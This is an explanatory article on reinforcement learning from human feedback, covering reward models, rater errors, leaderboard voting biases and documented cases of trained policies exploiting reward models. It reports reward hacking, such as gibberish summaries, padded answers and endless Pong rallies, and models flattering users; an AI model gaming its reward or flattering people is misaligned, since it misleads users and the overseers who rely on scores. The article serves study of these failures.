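# Human Approval as a Training Signal: How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Fails, and Whether Scale Helps

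## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback optimize?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, now usually a large language model, on people's judgments of its output. A language model first learns from a very large body of writing to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. This skill alone does not make it a good assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. When they asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it returned three more writing assignments, which is a plausible way for a page of writing assignments to continue.

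RLHF adds a later stage of training. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This training therefore raises predicted approval. Whether the answers also improve depends on how accurate the predictions are and how closely approval tracks quality.

### Why developers chose approval

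Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that turns behavior into a number. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write such a rule for most of what people want from a machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its designer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of sensor readings, and a simple approximation would often produce behavior that meets the definition but isn't what the designer wanted. Demonstrating the task works only if a person can perform it, which rules out, for instance, controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. But people can usually recognize a good result even when they can't define or demonstrate it.

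Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They chose comparisons rather than scores out of ten because people gave comparisons more consistently. With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, they trained a simulated robot to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too much for people to judge in full. The researchers therefore fitted a reward function to the comparisons and used it to score the rest, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its surroundings. This made the method practical, but it also meant that the robot was trained on predictions of human judgment.

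In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives much the same reason for using comparisons to train language models: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

### From demonstrations to a score

In 2022, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using the version of the method that became standard for language models. It begins with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained the model to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This produces a first policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy is what is being trained. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

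Imitation is limited as a training method because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or tact have no single correct example to copy. The next step is therefore to collect comparisons, each of which records which of two answers a rater judged better. These judgments are called preference data. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces an entry from PRISM, a public dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The question was who is president of South Africa. One answer was "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The rater preferred the other answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that this was correct as of the model's last update, and advised checking recent sources. As Lambert points out, though,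 the preferred answer in a comparison need not be correct, only better than the other one.

A reward model then learns from the preference data. It is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score r. Scores connect to choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

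P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will prefer each half the time. If A scores 1 higher than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), which means raters are predicted to prefer A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises that to 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's chance of winning.

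Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the two answers' scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose the higher-scored answer and 1.31 when the rater chose the other.

Only differences in score matter in this formula, because adding 10 to every answer's score changes no prediction. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of values. A split of 73 to 27 produces a difference of 1 whether every rater was somewhat unsure or about a quarter of them firmly wanted something else. Because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate even when the better option is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed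 a 10% chance that the rater chose at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

### From a score to a policy

In the last step, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each update. People don't rate answers at this stage, and the roughly 31,000 prompts used for it had no human labels. The score that training maximizes is called the proxy reward because it stands in for something else.

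Developers rarely maximize the score alone. The usual objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, and it is measured in nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. If π gives only answers that together had a tenth of the probability under π₀, and keeps their relative proportions, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat.

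Liu and colleagues set out the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, then with β = 1 the new policy favors the better-scored one by 2.7 to 1, the same 73% to 27% split that the reward model predicts among raters. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. A modest preference among raters becomes a near-certainty in the policy, and a mistaken difference in score is amplified by the same amount.

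Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit how far the policy could exploit the reward model. They also mixed some ordinary text prediction back into the training, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. In principle, a developer can then repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, training a new reward model on them and training the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues, however, got most of their comparisons from the earlier, supervised policies.

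Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training of the policy. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger n optimizes the score more strongly. Direct preference optimization fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the same penalized objective and Bradley–Terry formula, so the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before implicitly gives a score.

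### Quality, approval and the score

Discussions of RLHF often confuse three quantities. The first is the quality of an answer, meaning whether it is true and does what the user needed. The second is human approval, meaning how raters would judge the answer compared with others. The third is the reward model's score, which is the only one of the three that training optimizes.

Rating error is the difference between what raters approve of and what is actually good. Reward model error is the difference between the reward model's score and what raters would have said. If all three quantities sat on one scale, the relation would be

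score = quality + rating error + reward model error

Liu and colleagues write a single gap between "true utility" and the learned reward. It is useful to divide that gap into rating error and reward model error, although the two can't be measured separately because quality has no natural unit. More comparisons from the same raters can shrink reward model error, but they leave rating error unchanged and may even teach the reward model to reproduce it more faithfully. Reward model error is also easier to detect, because asking raters about more answers is enough to find it. Finding rating error requires a standard other than the raters' first opinion, such as a known correct answer or a more careful expert.

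The South African example could have gone wrong in either way. A rater who had not followed the news might have preferred "Jacob Zuma" because it was shorter, which would be rating error. The rater in fact chose well, but the winning answer was correct, long and cautious, and we cannot tell from a single comparison which of these features led to the choice. A reward model that attributed the choice to length would then score long answers higher than raters would, which is reward model error.

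InstructGPT shows how errors in human ratings can affect a trained model's answers. When researchers asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may therefore have favored hedged answers, and the reward model learned that preference. If this is right, the reward model predicted the ratings correctly, and the error was in the ratings themselves.

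Reward model error at this stage is hard to judge from test results. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters they had never seen with 69.6%. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have. But these figures were measured on answers much like those in the training data, and a policy starts to produce different ones as it trains.

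### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In RLHF, selecting high-scoring answers can be enough to cause this, without any intent to cheat. Suppose sixteen answers to a prompt are equally good, and each score is off by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer is the one with the largest error in its favor, and on average its score is about 1.8 too high.

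In this example, the chosen answer is as good as the rest, and only its score is misleading. Quality falls when the features that raise the score also make answers worse, as when padding pushes a clear answer off the first screen. Optimization then favors exactly those answers whose scores are too high. Liu and colleagues stress that it also changes which answers the policy produces, so the reward model ends up scoring kinds of text that were rare or absent when raters made their comparisons. High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee accurate scores on such text.

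Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in the video game Pong. In one experiment, they fitted the reward function only to human comparisons collected at the beginning of training. The reward function captured just part of the goal, and the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Any rater watching would have objected, but no new comparisons were being collected. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

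Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising but true quality falls. Researchers cannot observe true quality directly, so in experiments they substitute a gold reward, a measure they agree to treat as the truth, such as a correctness check or a larger reward model. Reward hacking is the broader term for raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve what it was meant to measure. It includes the endless rallies in Pong and cases where the score improves but quality stays flat.

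### What InstructGPT achieved

Even so, RLHF worked remarkably well. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, more than a hundred times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT in 85% of cases, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Raters who had supplied no training data favored InstructGPT by about the same margin. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

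These results measure approval, which is what the training aimed at. Quality mostly improved too, though less dramatically. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the RLHF models also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but the model with 1.3 billion parameters did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. This is only one benchmark, but that model is the one behind the paper's best-known result, and raters preferred its answers even though it had not become more truthful by this test.

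The approval also came from a particular group of people. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, that they followed instructions written by OpenAI, and that most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. The raters did not know who had sent a prompt or why, so they could misread what the user wanted. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about."

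### Human approval in 2026

Developers still use human comparisons to build leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the work that paid crowd workers do to improve its models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that train them.

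Cost is one reason to look for substitutes for human preference data. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as small, and adds that many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether. Some use AI raters, as in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. There, a language model compares two answers against written principles, and its choices replace a person's. Others use an existing reward model. The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage of RLHF but no new human labels. Its developers took prompts from an older human preference dataset but left its human verdicts out of the training. Instead, a publicly available reward model scored every answer, with a deduction for length, so any human approval in the signal was indirect.

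Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use that check as the training signal instead of human approval. The team behind the language model Mellum 2 chose correctness checks over RLHF because every prompt in its reinforcement learning data allowed one. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this avoided the need for a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal", which steers each update of the policy. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to RLHF, not a replacement, because a check on the final answer does not measure tone, safety or general helpfulness.

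The rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer, falls between these two. A language model judges each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a strong dependency on the quality of the judge. The judge often learns from other models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score each sample answer, and the judge is trained to reproduce their median score on every criterion.

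Rubrics can also reintroduce people's preferences. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method for models that generate images as well as text. The method starts from pairs of outputs with a recorded preference. A model drafts several rubrics for each pair, and a filter keeps those that favor the output the rater preferred. If the rater chose the wrong output, the filter keeps only rubrics that lead to the same mistake.

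## How closely do human ratings track quality?

Human ratings contain errors even before a model is trained on them. Researchers have checked ratings against the judgments of a second rater, a more careful reader, or people with no stake in the answer. These standards are also imperfect, so the evidence shows the direction of rating errors more reliably than their size.

### Agreement between raters

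OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A simple calculation shows what this might mean for accuracy. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and every rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% implies that each rater is right in about 84% of comparisons. Taking the majority verdict of three raters would raise accuracy to 93%, and using five would raise it to 97%.

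Treating agreement between raters as evidence of accuracy assumes that their errors are independent, which they may not be. If two raters both like long answers, they will agree even when the longer answer is worse, and a third rater with the same taste will agree with them. Ratings can therefore be far off even when agreement is high. Low agreement doesn't always mean that someone is wrong, since two people may want different things from an answer.

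Agreement also depends on what people are judging. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked online workers to check chatbot answers for ten kinds of error. They measured agreement with a statistic that equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It was 0.94 for whether an answer had refused a reasonable request, which is easy to spot, but only 0.64 for whether it contained a factual error, which takes work to check.

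Raters also agree less when they have to judge shades of meaning. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had two trained students label whether an answer endorsed what the user had done. The students agreed 84% of the time on answers with a clear verdict, but 49% of the time when "implicitly affirming" and "neutral" were also options.

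### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues studied what influences a single overall rating. They collected human-written reference answers and answers from four language models to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group of workers marked errors, and a separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, and much more than factual errors or misstatements of the text in the prompt.

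People may care little about such errors, or they may fail to notice them. The second experiment tested whether an answer's tone affects what they notice. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure, and asked new workers to look for errors. The researchers also checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rate. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

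| Tone of the answers | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstatements of the prompt: workers | Misstatements of the prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the answers became more assertive, the workers reported fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. In assertive answers, the workers reported errors at about an eleventh of the researchers' rate. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

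Lack of time is one likely reason for the misses. The workers earned £0.30 for scoring a pair of answers and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, scoring a pair took under a minute and a half, and checking one for errors took under three minutes. The instructions for the error check told workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they had little time for each claim.

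A lack of expertise can't explain the whole gap. A rater can catch a misstatement of the prompt just by reading the prompt and the answer closely, yet in answers generated with no instruction on tone, the workers reported a third as many misstatements as the researchers did. Spotting repetition requires even less knowledge, but the workers found it in 1.2% of assertive answers and the researchers in 10.5%.

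The exact figures deserve some caution. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. In the first experiment, they also combined four workers' verdicts on each answer by taking the most common one. If they did the same in the second, an error that only one of the four noticed would have counted as no error, which would widen the gap. Developers who pool ratings this way face the same problem, though, because a majority vote can discard the verdict of the one worker who read carefully.

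Overall impressions also affected judgments of specific errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly rated these answers lower more than 97% of the time. But they were also more likely to mark them as containing factual errors, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Looking for errors also affected overall scores. Workers who did so before giving an overall score gave scores that tracked those errors more closely. Developers can therefore change what a rating measures by changing what they ask raters to do first.

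Wu and Aji found similar evidence in *Style Over Substance*. They asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and answers with factual errors were rated more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

### Flattering answers

A confident tone can hide an error from any reader, while flattery works on the person who asked. Sharma and colleagues had already found a preference for agreement in the comparisons developers use for training. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people's ratings and what they intend to do next.

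The three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. In one dispute, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Forum readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every dispute. Participants read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

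Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher. Yet these replies made them less willing to apologize, take the initiative to improve matters or change their behavior. Willingness fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

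In the imagined disputes, people gave higher marks to advice that outside readers would have considered worse. The third experiment is less clear on this point because the researchers chose conflicts in which reasonable people could side with either party, so a chatbot that took the user's side was not necessarily wrong. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a taste for praise. Each participant rated replies from only one condition, whereas RLHF raters usually compare answers side by side.

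One of the experiments also varied the label on the reply, so that some participants believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had written the same text. The human label raised the quality rating by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, about as much as flattery did in the other two experiments (0.64 and 0.46). Participants were more skeptical of the AI label, but flattery changed their intentions just as much under either label.

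The forum readers, whose verdicts were the standard in the first two experiments, were also raters, but they had no stake in the disputes. This suggests that it matters who gives the feedback. A paid rater who judges a stranger's conversation is probably less swayed by flattery aimed at the stranger, but may misunderstand what the stranger needed, as OpenAI's contractors could. People who rate answers to their own questions know what they wanted, but are probably more easily swayed by flattery because it is aimed at them.

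Cheng and colleagues also measured how common such replies are in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. They report that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this figure is in percentage points. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while a table in the preprint gives an average of about 87% for the models. The difference is 48 points, which means the models endorsed users more than twice as often. On forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for the forum's verdict. On descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The reported 49 is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47.

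These rates for advice and harmful acts count only replies that took an explicit position, and most did not. Across all replies to the general requests, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The ratio is still about two to one, but the gap is only 13 percentage points.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Laboratory studies use small groups and chosen prompts. The largest public collection of ratings comes from Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into a score for each model with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use to score answers. On its scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 64%.

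Visitors vote partly on presentation. In August 2024, the team behind the site estimated by how much, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added four features of each answer to the formula: its length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. With style control, as they called it, the predicted probability that model A beats model B becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

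Here s is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight voters give to that feature. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together, so wins that answer length or formatting can explain no longer raise a model's estimated strength.

The differences are proportional. For length, the team calculated (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), then normalized the result to get z. Before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

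Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization sets the standard deviation to 1, as is common, an answer longer by one standard deviation beats an equally strong model's answer 56% of the time. When the team left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, which means much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

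A bias of this size can reorder models that are otherwise close. After the rankings were adjusted for style, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Hosking and colleagues had found a similar preference among their paid workers, who favored longer answers up to the point where repetition became a problem.

But raters can be right to prefer a longer answer, which may explain more or reach the right result by working through a problem step by step. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and could not separate such cases from padding. Style control can therefore underrate a model whose longer answers are better. The right adjustment also varies with the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena left style control off by default in August 2025 for models that search the web, because style affected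 votes on those models differently.

There is less evidence on how often visitors vote for the wrong answer. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled data, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer had invented dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. If votes were random, a checker who always picked a winner would disagree with about half of them, so taken at face value, this result suggests the votes are no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the site's ability to separate strong models from weak ones. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in finding the votes unreliable, and its staff's judgments are themselves human ratings.

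### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a different version of the model, which Meta called an "experimental chat version", took second place on LMArena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 matchups, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

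Meta answered that it experiments with many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customized models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But readers could not tell from the name that the result did not apply to the model they could download.

Style control corrected for only a little of this, moving the experimental version from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Ranks exaggerate the distance because many models had nearly equal scores, and the two versions may also have differed in substance. But voters may well have been responding to features that the adjustment did not cover. That same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Such a correction can remove only the effects of preferences that someone has thought to measure, and a developer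 who tunes a model for votes can find others.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A leaderboard can mislead even when every vote is sound. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about 2 million of the site's matchups, covering 243 models, and found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

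This is best-of-n sampling with whole models instead of answers, and luck inflates the winning score in the same way. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error of the two scores overlap, so the result is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise by publishing only the higher score. With margins of about 21 points either way, the highest score among 27 identical copies of a model would on average be a little over 20 points too high.

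The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though their summary gives about 100 points for 10 versions. LMArena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimated a gain of about 11 points, equivalent to a 51.6% win rate, after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive after release. LMArena also rejected the charge of favoritism, saying that a policy it published in March 2024 allows any developer to test as many versions as the site has capacity for.

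New votes remove luck from a model's score but not a preference that voters share, because new voters are likely to have it too. LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models, which is true if voters recognize the best one. In a second test by Singh and colleagues, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and both had looked like good candidates on the company's internal measures. A developer would naturally release the higher-scoring version, but its lead could reflect real quality, luck or a style that voters enjoy.

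Access to the site's data may also let companies raise their models' scores without making them much better overall. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. The researchers also trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard results are weak evidence about human votes, because the test has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge.

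According to its changelog, Arena has filtered out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns since September 2025. Since then, it has also labeled scores "preliminary" for models it tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive.

### Where ratings work well

Ratings are most reliable when the rater can see the quality being judged. Hosking and colleagues' workers recognized refusals consistently and almost always noticed when an answer had been written for a different prompt. For qualities such as tone or the appeal of a product description, a reader's reaction is much of what a developer wants to know. Ratings can favor the more accurate model even though accuracy is harder to see, as when the InstructGPT raters preferred a model that made things up about half as often as its predecessor.

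When LMSYS adjusted its leaderboard for style, 14 of the 20 models in its overall comparison moved by three places or fewer, and the first-placed model stayed first. Singh, Nan and colleagues, who are critics of the leaderboard, still wrote in slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if "done right". Unlike a fixed set of questions with known answers, public voting covers the open-ended requests that people actually make.

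Harder prompts can make the votes more informative. In November 2025, the site added a separate ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most specific knowledge and reasoning, and reported sharper differences between models on those prompts. People who ask expert questions are more likely to know the subject, though they still may not be able to check the answers.

Economic evidence also suggests that users respond to more than presentation. In a draft paper on LMArena, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated demand for language models and users' gains from model improvements. He attributed 61% of the average user's gain to greater intelligence. For coding, where users can often run an answer and see whether it works, the share was 71%.

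## What have trained models exploited in reward models?

A reward model learns its raters' errors and adds some of its own. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy produce more of whatever raises the score. The documented results range from gibberish that any reader would reject to long, tidy answers that many readers like.

### Summaries that became gibberish

OpenAI produced an early example while training models to summarize posts from the forum Reddit. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons of short summaries, trained a reward model on them and then trained a policy against it, with a penalty for KL divergence. Raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time over those the posts' authors had written.

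The researchers also tested how hard they could optimize the score before it stopped being useful. They took an earlier version of the reward model, trained a series of policies against it with different penalties, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, raters judged the summaries less favorably than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

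The most heavily optimized policy wrote almost the same thing about every post. Its summary of a complaint that a landlord had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", mentioned harm "both financially and relationally", and ended with an obscene plea for help. Its summary of a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics described a "28yo dude" who also "stubbornly postponees" his new hobby, suffers "both personally and academically" as a result, and begs for change.

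Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still gave the rough gist of the post. A rater might want a summary of a request for advice to name the problem, what the writer has tried, what is at stake and what the writer is asking, and each stock phrase resembles one of these. The reward model had probably learned to give high scores to signs of these elements, and the policy supplied all of them whether or not they fitted the post.

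Stiennon and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward model's limited capacity and to comparisons that covered only a narrow range of summaries. The gibberish was far outside that range. The policy that produced it had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the starting policy. Since summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, each token was on average at least 180 times more likely than under the starting policy. The raters did not cause the failure, since they agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons and rejected the gibberish when they saw it. The gibberish did no harm outside the laboratory because the researchers had trained these policies only to see what would happen.

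### Longer answers

The same project found a milder bias, toward longer summaries, that has turned out to be much more common. Raters made small edits to improve some summaries. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, close to the 84.1% rate at which other people preferred it. But when the edits made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

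Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences based on website users' votes for each answer. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote good replies and, when told to, bad ones.

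In all three, training raised the reward and made the answers longer. To measure how much of the reward gain length did not explain, the researchers sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. If training had improved the answers in other ways, 100-token answers should have scored higher after training than before. The researchers averaged these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group, and divided the result by the total gain in reward.

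| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the only set with labels from human raters, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and only about 2% came from other changes. The 2% is a rough figure because few answers after training were as short as those before it. With a stronger KL penalty, which held the average length to 120 tokens, the share not due to length was 15%. Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already near the maximum length when training began.

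The last row of the table comes from an experiment that dispensed with the reward model. The researchers gave each answer a score based only on its length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly that length scores 1, and an answer half or one and a half times as long scores 0.5. The rule ignores the answer's content, yet policies trained on it beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did.

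The judges in these comparisons were language models imitating human annotators, and they may favor long answers. But length alone can't explain the wins. When the researchers had the starting model write eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The policy trained on length won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty made the difference, because repetitive padding would have moved the policy far from its starting point and so it had to lengthen its answers by adding description. Without the penalty, the win rate dropped to 53%.

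Two WebGPT samples show why longer answers are hard to judge as a group. The first question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet could separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, and discussed the other options at length. The second question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The original answer was a single sentence about muscle memory. The trained model began with much the same point, added discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

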